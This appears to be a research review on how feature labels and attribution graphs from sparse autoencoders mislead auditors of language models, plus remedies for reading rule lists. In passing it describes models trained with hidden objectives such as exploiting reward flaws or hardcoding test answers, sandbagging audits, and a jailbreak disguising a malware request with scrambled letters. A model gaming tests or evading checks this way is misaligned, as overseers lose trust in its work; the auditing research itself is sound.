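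The omission matters more in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model correctly picks option B, 1945, and the graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". The researchers found three "correct answer" features that also play a crucial role, but their influence seems to pass through the attention weights. An auditor who saw only the graph might conclude that the model favours the letter B or doesn't use its knowledge of the date. Later work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) took up this problem.

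Error nodes can hide what activated a feature. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. In a prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph showed active refusal features but not what had activated them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a similar problem in another set of feature graphs. The circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

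Pruning removes further influences, including ones that the method can represent. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared several thresholds using a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for. At the default threshold, the graph had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87. The simplified diagrams in the two papers are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they omit necessary but unsurprising parts, such as features that mark a prompt as arithmetic. Readers therefore have no figure for how much these diagrams leave out.

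Features can also matter by being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the model something. Features for known people and known answers suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model might decline to answer without this suppression. A graph normally shows only active features, so it would omit the suppressed group, and the path from Jordan to "basketball" would seem to explain the answer by itself.

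The researchers found this by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, for whom the "can't answer" features stay active. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport. The account is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, and the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

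Lastly, a graph covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features in a box labelled "say during" in one of these graphs cover only some of the contexts in which the model produces the word, though the label may suggest a general mechanism. This is another case of the splitting and absorption of SAE features. Grouping features by hand only partly solves the problem, because the right members of a group change from prompt to prompt.

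### Active on one thing, used for another

Lindsey and colleagues found that one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on texts about law and government in Texas. "Texas law" would be a fair label, but on the Dallas prompt the feature contributes because it represents Texas, and the law part is irrelevant. A reader who saw "Texas law → Austin" might wrongly think the model used the state's legislature to identify the capital.

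In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature in the Michael Jordan group is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. A label based on its strongest examples would probably mention synergy and make the node look like a mistake. The researchers included the feature in the group because it shares a relevant aspect with the others on this prompt.

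A label can also describe the result of a computation when the feature represents an earlier step. For the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes another feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a 6-and-9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because they relied only on example texts and what followed the feature's activity in them. They noticed such errors because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

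Ten ordered pairs of final digits have a sum ending in 5, but at most two of them, 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, activate the feature. The label "sum ends in 5" is therefore wrong for at least 80% of these pairs. A reader could have caught the mistake from the graph, which shows this feature feeding into the one for sums ending in 5. Few other subjects can be checked so completely, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

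Researchers have started to assess what activates a feature separately from how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests whether texts written to fit a label activate the feature more than neutral texts do, and whether the label matches how the model's output changes when researchers amplify the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) likewise gives each feature one score for its relation to the input and another for its relation to the output.

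The tokens that a feature's direction would directly promote are easy to compute, but how well they indicate the feature's effect varies by layer. According to *From Input to Output* (2026), these tokens often just repeat the words that activate the feature in early layers, and come closer to its effect in late layers. In the middle layers, neither the activating texts nor the promoted tokens reliably indicate what the feature does to the output. Ameisen and colleagues also find middle-layer features the hardest to label, because they tend to be more abstract.

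A very precise label doesn't guarantee a large effect either. *From Correlation to Cause* examined ten features that each respond to a particular first name. The three most selective features, for Sid, Eve and Adam, had the three smallest effects when ablated, even though Sid's had a selectivity ratio of 321 to 1. Across all ten, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it is better evidence against ranking features by selectivity than for the claim that selective features generally have smaller effects.

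### Reading a feature's role from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study features using the weights of the SAE and the language model instead of the example texts. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's representation of each input token, and its decoder direction with the weights that turn the residual stream into scores for output tokens. They also calculate how the decoder direction would affect each attention head in the next layer.

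Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B passed all three tests, as did 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs. For the two Gemma models, they ranged from about 50% with the loosest settings tried to 10% with the strictest.

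Features in the remaining three quarters can still have clear roles, because the spelling test favours features that promote variants of one word, such as "trust" and "distrust". For example, a "say a capital" feature that promotes "Austin", "Sacramento" and "Boston" could fail. The 24% is also not an accuracy rate for labels, because Liu and Deng didn't check labels made from activating texts against the roles they calculated.

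Their results show that what activates a feature can differ from what it promotes. In Llama, many early features match a coherent set of input tokens, but almost none promote a coherent set of output tokens. By the final layer, over half promote a coherent set of output tokens, and very few match input tokens. A label based on activating texts could therefore be right about what activates an early Llama feature but give no idea of its effect. In Gemma, which uses the same table of weights for input and output tokens, the input and output sides follow similar patterns.

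Ablation supports the calculated roles. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a non-semantic feature of similar size, active at the same place in the text, changed that token's score by about 0.1 or less. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

Some features instead steer the next layer's attention. Liu and Deng identified features that direct a head's attention towards a few targets, and compared ablating each one with ablating a comparable feature that lacked this role. In the median pair, ablating the attention-directing feature changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much. An attribution graph has no edge for this influence because it holds attention fixed. If transcoder features, which Liu and Deng did not study, also steer attention, a node could have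 a major role that neither its label nor its edges reveal.

### ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the labelling of graphs and base the labels on what each node does there. Their nodes are individual units of the model's MLPs, known as neurons, so they don't need a transcoder. For each neuron, ADAG calculates two lists on every prompt:

effect of input token i on the neuron = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

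effect of the neuron on output j = m · ∂zⱼ/∂m

Here xᵢ represents the token, m is the neuron's activity and zⱼ is the score of a possible next token. The ∂ terms are the rates at which one quantity changes with another.

The words that cause a neuron to activate can appear much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues found that the preceding eight tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In later layers, a reader who looks only at the words near the activation may miss what caused it.

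ADAG then groups neurons that have similar inputs and similar effects. If two neurons respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer, their similarity is zero. When ADAG sorted neurons from a set of questions about state capitals into 64 groups, almost none of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs for three standard clustering methods. This matters for labels because a group that mixes opposing neurons could have a coherent description of its input but no consistent role.

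ADAG uses one language model to describe each group's inputs and another to describe its effects. Each description's score is the correlation between the calculated values and the values a model predicts from the description. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, human and automatic descriptions of the inputs scored about the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. However, ADAG used the best-scoring of 20 automatic descriptions for each group, which probably accounts for some of the advantage.

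ADAG, run from start to finish on the Dallas question, produced labels that mostly agreed with the results of ablation. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced that probability to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled as working against southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

A second, less reassuring test used a prompt in which a hurried user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. ADAG labelled 20 groups of neurons using 150 variants of this prompt. The researchers then ran the original prompt with individual groups switched off or their activity doubled, and generated 50 answers each time. Without any change, 28% of the answers gave harmful advice.

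| Group label | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The label "pills safety redirect" correctly suggests that the group prevents harmful answers. Two other labels are misleading. Going by their labels, switching off "medication safety deflection" should have led to more harmful answers, but there were none. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have led to fewer, but harmful answers doubled. The margins of error are about 6 points at most, so either result is unlikely to be due to chance.

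Both labels fit the differences between prompts. Prompt variants tended to produce fewer harmful answers when the "deflection" group had more influence, and slightly more when the "unsafe" group did. Neither pattern predicted what happened when the researchers changed the group itself. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group mainly helps the model follow instructions in general, which its label doesn't suggest.

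### Grouping by description alone

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) try a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The language model GPT-5 mini describes each feature in a graph from five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The model then sorts the descriptions into labelled groups, starting with the 50 most influential features. Its input includes the prompt and the most likely answers, but not the edges, the layers or the features' positions in the text. Annotating a graph this way costs about 5 to 60 cents, whereas a researcher may need one to two hours to annotate one.

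The method was tested on 100 questions like the Dallas one, each with a state or country as the intermediate step. It found a group for that step in 97 graphs and missed relevant features in two. The remaining graph contained none. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so the groups affected the output. However, the task suits the method, because a feature's label and its role are likely to match. In the Dallas question, for example, both are likely to be "Texas".

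Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with the human groups in 15 annotated graphs. In one test, a language model had to pick a group's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81% of the time with automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67% with the human groups. In a second test, on identifying which texts activate a group, both kinds of group scored 82%.

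The first test favours the automatic groups because the method formed them by comparing descriptions. People sometimes group features that look different but feed the same node. Such a group can reflect the computation accurately and still score badly. Neither test measures whether a label describes what the group does in the graph.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features by how they respond to additional prompts related to the original one. This gives information about features beyond a single prompt, but a feature's responses are not the same as its effects.

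Labels that take little effort to produce make it practical to search many graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had a model shortlist ten, and judged two of them interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features labeled "river" are active although the text mentions no water. When the model continued writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the river features reflect planning. With only the label as evidence, this remains a hypothesis, because the features might respond to "North Fork" as a typical river name without affecting what comes next.

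On arithmetic, the method's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the computation. Features for the final digits of the two numbers and features for the final digit of their sum are active on much the same texts, and the method ignores the edges that would distinguish them.

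## What audits of language models show about misreading

Nobody seems to have published a study of a language model that directly measures how much a feature label or circuit component misleads when read alone. Researchers could measure this by showing the label or component alone to one group of auditors and with the rest of the explanation to another, then comparing their conclusions. The existing evidence is indirect. Some experiments compare auditors who have an interpretability tool with auditors who don't, usually with language models as the auditors. Other work tests the features themselves, and one study looks at how lay people read explanations of much simpler models.

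### Misreading and missing signal

An auditor who looks at a feature can reach a wrong conclusion for two reasons. *Misreading* means drawing a conclusion that the fragment doesn't support and that its context would correct. *Missing signal* means that the tool's output contains nothing relevant to the question, so even a perfect reader would do no better with it and the auditor needs a different tool.

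In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give an example of each. They showed language models a transcript from Gemma-3-27B and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what Gemma did. The examples involve a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences, but feature labels could mislead in the same way.

In one transcript, a user asks what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looks up the channel "xqc". That name occurs in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using it when the researchers changed the default. The autoencoder's descriptions at "xqc" mention famous streamers, and xQc is one. The auditor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and gave a 32% chance that changing the default would matter, compared with 56% without the descriptions.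 The descriptions may well be accurate about what Gemma associates with the name, but they don't explain why Gemma used it.

In the other transcript, Gemma turns the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" into a story about an actor's secret charity work. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removes the charity from the story. The description at "Crew" mentions only a 1960s television show, so the signal is missing. The auditor still moved further from the truth, from 34% to 20%, because it took the missing signal as evidence that the word didn't matter. Missing signal can therefore lead to misreading when the reader expects the tool to reveal every cause.

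Average accuracy is a poor way to distinguish a tool without signal from one that informs some readers and misleads as many others, because both leave accuracy roughly unchanged. We also need to know whether the output contains the answer, and which of the readers' answers changed.

### From one feature to five

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, estimated how much information the output contains. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. A third language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human judge and had to decide which of the two had continued a given text. The judge saw the text, the continuation and the labels of the one to five most important SAE features.

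Guo and colleagues compared this judge with an ideal reader who knows exactly how often each combination of features occurs with each model. For the ideal reader,

value of the features = best possible accuracy with them − best possible accuracy by guessing

This value rose up to three features and then levelled off, within about 4% of the most that the researchers thought any reader could gain. The judge gained much less:

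| Features shown | Gain in the judge's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 points | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 points | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 points | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 4 points | 3 to 5 |

On average, a single feature neither helped nor hurt the judge, so this result is not evidence that features mislead when read alone. The experiment also wasn't designed to test the effect of context. A second or third feature adds new evidence about the model but doesn't clarify the first, and the judge never had to rely on a feature alone because it always saw the text and its continuation.

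The step from three features to five is more suggestive, because it helped the ideal reader very little but doubled the judge's gain. Redundant features may help an imperfect reader make sense of the ones already there, or the longer list of unpleasant labels may have made the judge more likely to call a model toxic.

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that readers understood the explanation. In the same paper, Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI model. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7.

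### Labels that lack the answer

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested for missing signal by planting hidden rules in language models. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions, for instance whether to buy a car, given ten facts such as its price, colour and condition. Each copy followed its own decision tree, which used one to four of the facts. A third of the copies also learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third learned no explanation.

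The auditor, GPT-5.1, saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool. It wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 new inputs. The table shows the share of the model's answers that the rule predicted correctly, with margins of error of about 2 points.

| Shown besides the ten examples | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
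| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features with labels | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The two methods in the bottom rows use gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's preference for yes over no is to each part of the input. These methods added about 3 to 5 points when the model gave no explanation or a false one.

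To find out why, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for every fact, then checked whether a fact scored higher in models whose rule used it. With the gradient methods, every fact scored higher in those models at least 79% of the time. With SAE features, this happened about half the time, no better than chance.

The features mostly reflected what the input was about. One copy of the model answered yes for every used car and no for every new one. A list of its active features included some for the condition of goods, mixed in with features for BMWs, car models and vehicle safety. The list didn't show which features were active because the prompt mentioned a topic and which were active because the topic decided the answer.

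An auditor who concluded from the label "describing condition" that condition determined the answer would be misreading the label, even though the conclusion is correct in this case. In practice, the labels seem to have had little influence either way, apparently because they carried little useful information. When the model had learned no explanation, 69.5% of the facts named by auditors who had seen SAE features were relevant, compared with 69.0% for auditors who had seen only the examples.

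False explanations misled the auditors who read them. These auditors named the irrelevant facts cited in the explanations 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance. For auditors with SAE features, the observed and expected rates were both 11.3%.

The chance-level score for SAE features means that their labels lacked the answer, though the features themselves may have contained it. Zhong and colleagues counted a feature towards a fact only if its label mentioned that fact, so a relevant feature with a vague label was not counted. The SAEs also came from the original Gemma, before the copies learned their rules.

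Even a correct list of relevant facts is only part of a rule. In trees that used four facts, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right facts by about 23 points, but accuracy by less than 4. The auditor also needs to know what happens at each of the 15 decision points in such a tree.

### Labels that change the auditor's mind

The main experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used naturally occurring behaviours, such as a coding mistake that Gemma made because of misleading variable names. The auditor judged 1,294 claims that an edit to the prompt would change a behaviour, and the researchers had already tested each edit. An auditor with SAE access could make up to five requests. Each request covered up to 32 tokens and returned the labels of the 15 most active features at each token. The scores below give the chance that the auditor rated a true claim as more likely than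 a false one.

| Auditor | Transcript only | With SAE labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 |

Gemini's score fell significantly. A lack of signal in the labels can't alone explain the drop, because Gemini could have ignored them and kept its original score, so the labels must have misled or distracted it.

Opus looks unaffected on average, but with SAE labels it changed its answer on 13% of the claims where the edit mattered and 8% of those where it didn't. About three quarters of the changes in each group were towards "no effect". Given the sizes of the groups, about 80 answers went from right to wrong and about 55 from wrong to right.

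Some of these answers would probably have changed if Opus had simply answered twice. But the lean towards "no effect" is hard to explain by chance. Where the edit really had no effect, Opus had already said so about 74% of the time, so random changes would mostly have been away from "no effect".

A likely reason is that tools of this kind describe concepts without connecting them. The researchers checked this only for the natural-language autoencoder. In 479 cases where the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour, its output included this causal link only 3 times. SAE labels are even shorter. An auditor who sees one label for the edited words and another for the behaviour, with nothing connecting them, may conclude that there is no link.

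### Features that predict errors

People who inspect a model often look for features that correlate with its mistakes. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent half an hour exploring a news classifier, and one of the questions they considered was which features correlate with errors. Such a correlation doesn't show that the feature causes the errors, though readers may take it that way.

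In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether that step is justified. They ran two small Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from SAE features. Given one wrong and one right answer, the classifiers picked out the wrong one about 72% of the time.

Many features can predict errors for superficial reasons. The researchers therefore discarded those that closely tracked the letter of the correct option, the prompt's format, the order of the options or the type of text. After further selection, they edited 55 of the remaining features, one at a time, and checked whether the answer changed.

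Changing features that were active when the model was wrong rarely corrected its answers. In about 41,000 trials on the words of the question and the options, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. Changing the chosen features still corrected more wrong answers than changing random ones (0.19% compared with 0.06%), but the researchers found no consistent direction of effect when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options. The statement "This feature is active when the model is wrong" can therefore be accurate, but there is little support for reading it alone to mean that the feature makes the model wrong.

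These results don't rule out that the features contribute to errors. Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited one feature at a time, so features that can replace one another, as in an OR gate, would seem to have no effect. No one in the study read the features and drew conclusions from them, so it shows that people could misread them but not how often they do.

The same paper reports that 95.5% of the features selected by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier error-prediction method, failed the check for superficial patterns. This is weaker evidence against these features than it seems, because a feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures. If the measures were independent, 59% of all features would fail in any one setting. Editing HalluSAE's features shifted the model's scores much more but did not correct significantly more answers.

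### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and auditors try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one with four human teams, and three of them found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. This result shows that audits can succeed, but not how many false leads the teams followed or whether a feature read out of context started any of those leads.

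Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent so they could repeat the game many times. Their 56 models have 14 hidden behaviours between them. SAE features gave little benefit overall but clearly helped in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the features and in 1 of 16 without them. Feature labels about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask the right questions.

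Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. One of its features had the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agents still asked ordinary questions about puzzles and code, and didn't find the cheating. They failed to follow up a useful label more than they misinterpreted it, so showing them more of the explanation might not have helped.

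The clearest misreading that Sheshadri and colleagues report came from written summaries of conversations, not features. The summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy. Another tool altered models' activations to make them more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents' success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

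AuditBench can't measure how often agents draw wrong conclusions, because each agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any one is right, even if the other nine are wrong. In a real audit, a single false accusation could delay a model's release or send its developers looking for a problem that isn't there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes how a model might be wrongly accused of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The auditors in that game didn't use SAEs, but the researchers later found a refusal feature that was prominent on the test questions and not on ordinary prompts. The researchers thought the auditors might have mistaken it for evidence of sandbagging, though nobody actually did.

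The label may also be at fault. *DECODE* (2026) reports that different labelling systems often give the same feature contradictory descriptions. An audit that records only the final verdict can't show whether the reader was careless or read a bad label carefully.

### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

The best evidence about human readers comes from outside language-model research. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them explanations of simple models that predict disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body-mass index.

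Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a chart of the most important measurements shows that BMI matters, but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct about what it shows |
|---|---|
| Map of how two measurements affect the prediction | 85% |
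| Chart of each measurement's importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual ("with glucose of 150 and BMI of 30, the prediction would be low risk") | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did far worse on what the explanations left out. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer, compared with 33% expected from guessing among the three options. The published regression results imply rates of roughly 20% to 27% for the other explanations, which is below chance. Most participants evidently drew their own conclusions about the missing information.

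Participants who scored well on understanding what the explanations showed were no better at noticing what was missing. Those who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who realised they couldn't, so auditors can't rely on feeling unsure when they misread an explanation.

Background knowledge probably accounts for some of these errors. Most people believe a high BMI is unhealthy and could have answered "true" without consulting the chart. Similarly, an auditor who already suspects a model of lying may treat a feature labelled "deception" as stronger evidence than it is.

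Xuan and colleagues didn't include a condition that supplied the missing information, so we can't tell how many errors that information would have prevented. It probably wouldn't have prevented all of them, since the Stanford students made mistakes even when they had a complete decision list.

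## Displays and tools that keep the context in view

Most people don't notice when an explanation leaves something out, so whoever publishes or displays a fragment has to supply the context. Researchers have built several tools that could help, but none of their experiments compared people who saw a fragment alone with people who saw it in context, and most measured something other than misreading.

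| Remedy | What researchers have measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the context into the rule | Speed and accuracy with longer sets of rules | Many more lines |
| Show how the rules combine | Speed and accuracy with different layouts | Space |
| Search for conflicts by machine | Faults found, cases generated and speed | Computing time, and expert time to settle conflicts |
| Inspect neighbouring parts | Judgments of three experts | About two hours per expert |

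### Writing the context into the rule

The most direct remedy is to print a rule's effective condition. Lakkaraju and colleagues do this for the third rule in their medical list, and the printed condition also excludes anyone who matches the lung-cancer or depression rule above it.

The lung-cancer exclusion is awkward because a patient can escape that rule in three ways. If every rule has to be a plain list of conditions joined by "and", rule 3 becomes three rules:

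- BMI ≥ 0.2, age ≥ 60, no risk of depression, no respiratory illness: diabetes
- BMI ≥ 0.2, age ≥ 60, no risk of depression, non-smoker: diabetes
- BMI ≥ 0.2, age ≥ 60, no risk of depression, age under 50: diabetes

Nobody can match the third rule, so we can delete it. The other two have a misreading share of zero, and we can quote either one alone.

The number of rules that a line expands into grows quickly further down the list. A patient reaches the final "else" only if none of the six rules above it applies. The lung-cancer rule can fail to apply in three ways, each of the two-condition rules in two ways, and each of the others in one way. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, so the line "everyone else: diabetes" becomes up to twelve rules of six conditions each.

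| Line of the list | Rules after full expansion | Without impossible or redundant rules | Excluding only earlier rules with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lung cancer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Depression | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Diabetes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Depression | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Diabetes | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 6. Depression | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 7. Everyone else: diabetes | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 49 | 41 | 28 |

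The right-hand column leaves out exclusions that don't affect the diagnosis. For example, lines 2 and 4 both predict depression, so line 4 doesn't need to exclude patients whom line 2 has already classified. This reduces the total to 28 rules that are safe to quote alone, but readers can no longer tell from them which line of the original list produced the diagnosis.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much extra length slows readers. Participants were given unordered rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, a subject nobody already knows about. They had to predict a suitable item, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed results from the 367 who passed a practice test and did not take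 too long over any question.

| Change to the rules | Effect on time, food | Effect on time, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's outcome | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of defined by name | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each input condition | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

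These times are for correct answers. New concepts had a statistically significant effect on time in both settings, lines and outcome terms in only one, and repetition in neither. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this led participants to take longer over anything difficult. The researchers would expect more mistakes under a time limit.

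The results are fairly encouraging for expansion, which mostly repeats the same few conditions. They also suggest writing an exception out where it applies. A learned default rule that ends in "not ab0" uses a named concept, and participants were slower with named concepts even though the rules were shorter. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that separate definitions may make a set of rules harder to scan.

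Length would still be a problem for a whole list. Going from 7 lines to 28 would add 21 to 25 seconds per question if each line added as much time as in the experiment, which tested at most ten lines. Most of the added conditions are also negations, which take more effort to read. Length is a much smaller problem for someone who quotes only rule 3, because each of its two usable versions is just two conditions longer than the original.

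These experiments measure the drawbacks of expanding rules but not the benefit, because every participant saw the complete set of rules. Nobody seems to have tested whether people misread an expanded rule less often than the original.

A display for one patient can be much shorter. *No silver bullet* (2023) explains a single prediction with a minimal sufficient reason. For a 65-year-old non-smoker with a BMI of 0.3 and no recorded risk of depression, that reason matches the second version of rule 3, so the display needs only one of the 28 rules. *No silver bullet* also argues that if a model is interpretable, a person should be able to find such an explanation by hand. That can be difficult for a long decision list.

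### Showing how the rules combine

Another option is to keep the rules short and show readers their combined result. The coloured grid of file permissions showed the outcome after the system had resolved every conflict, but its gain over the standard display was small and could have been due to chance.

*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) tested layouts that make it easier to find all the rules that are relevant to a case. In an ordinary list, one rule may mention calcium first and another may mention it last. In an *aligned* layout, each feature has its own column, so the reader can scan the calcium column and pick out the rules that match.

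The experiment used 18 rules that predict a high or low risk of an invented disease from the levels of eight minerals. The data were really about diabetes, but the researchers renamed the features because people in a pilot had answered from what they already knew about diabetes and hardly used the display. They recruited 338 people and gave each person one of four layouts. Some questions asked for the most common prediction among the rules that match a given person, and others asked what the rules for high risk had in common.

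| Aligned layout | Time to find a prediction | Accuracy | Time to describe a risk group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −18.4 seconds | +3 points | −7.4 seconds | 0 points |
| Graphics | −19.4 seconds | +2 points | −11.5 seconds | −2 points |
| Text and graphics | −18.6 seconds | +2 points | −9.9 seconds | +1 point |

The table compares each layout with an ordinary text list, on which both kinds of question took about 40 seconds. Alignment nearly halved the time needed to find a prediction but barely changed accuracy, which was already close to 100% with the text list. The experiment therefore can't show whether alignment would prevent mistakes on harder questions.

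The questions also told participants to consider every matching rule. People who misread a fragment usually don't know they need to look for other rules, and a layout that speeds up the search won't help those who don't search. *Visualizing Rule Sets*, a longer account of the same experiment, notes that alignment takes more space and can make a single rule harder to read because the rule's conditions may be far apart on the page.

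None of the layouts calculated the model's answer. A simple display that did so could print the misreading share next to each rule. Beside "BMI ≥ 0.2, age ≥ 60: diabetes", it might note that the list gives 400 of the 1,000 matching patients on file a different diagnosis. The note takes one line however long the effective condition is, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient is among the 400.

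### Searching for conflicts by machine

Someone who reads two rules may not realise they can conflict. The satisfiability check for decision sets finds such pairs automatically, and Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat, which does something similar for laws written in Catala. CUTECat runs the whole program instead of comparing rules two at a time, so it reports only conflicts that no other part of the law prevents.

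CUTECat runs the program on one concrete household and records every condition that affects the result. It then reverses the last of these conditions, uses a solver to find a household that fits the new combination, and runs the program again. It repeats this until it has tried every path it can find.

In the simplified income tax, the first household has no income and no children, so it qualifies for the low-income rate and pays nothing. Reversing the condition about children produces a household with no income and three children. This household matches both exceptions, so CUTECat reports a conflict. Reversing the condition about income then produces two households with an income of $10,000.01, one that pays the base rate of 20% and one with three children that pays 15%. These four cases cover the whole law.

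Amounts such as $10,000.01 are inconvenient for lawyers who want to check a case by hand. For each path, the tool therefore looks first for amounts that are multiples of 100, then multiples of 10, then whole numbers. In a restricted version of the French housing-benefit rules, 87% of the 17,435 generated cases could use multiples of 100, and only 30 cases needed cents. Searching for round amounts made the analysis about 4% slower.

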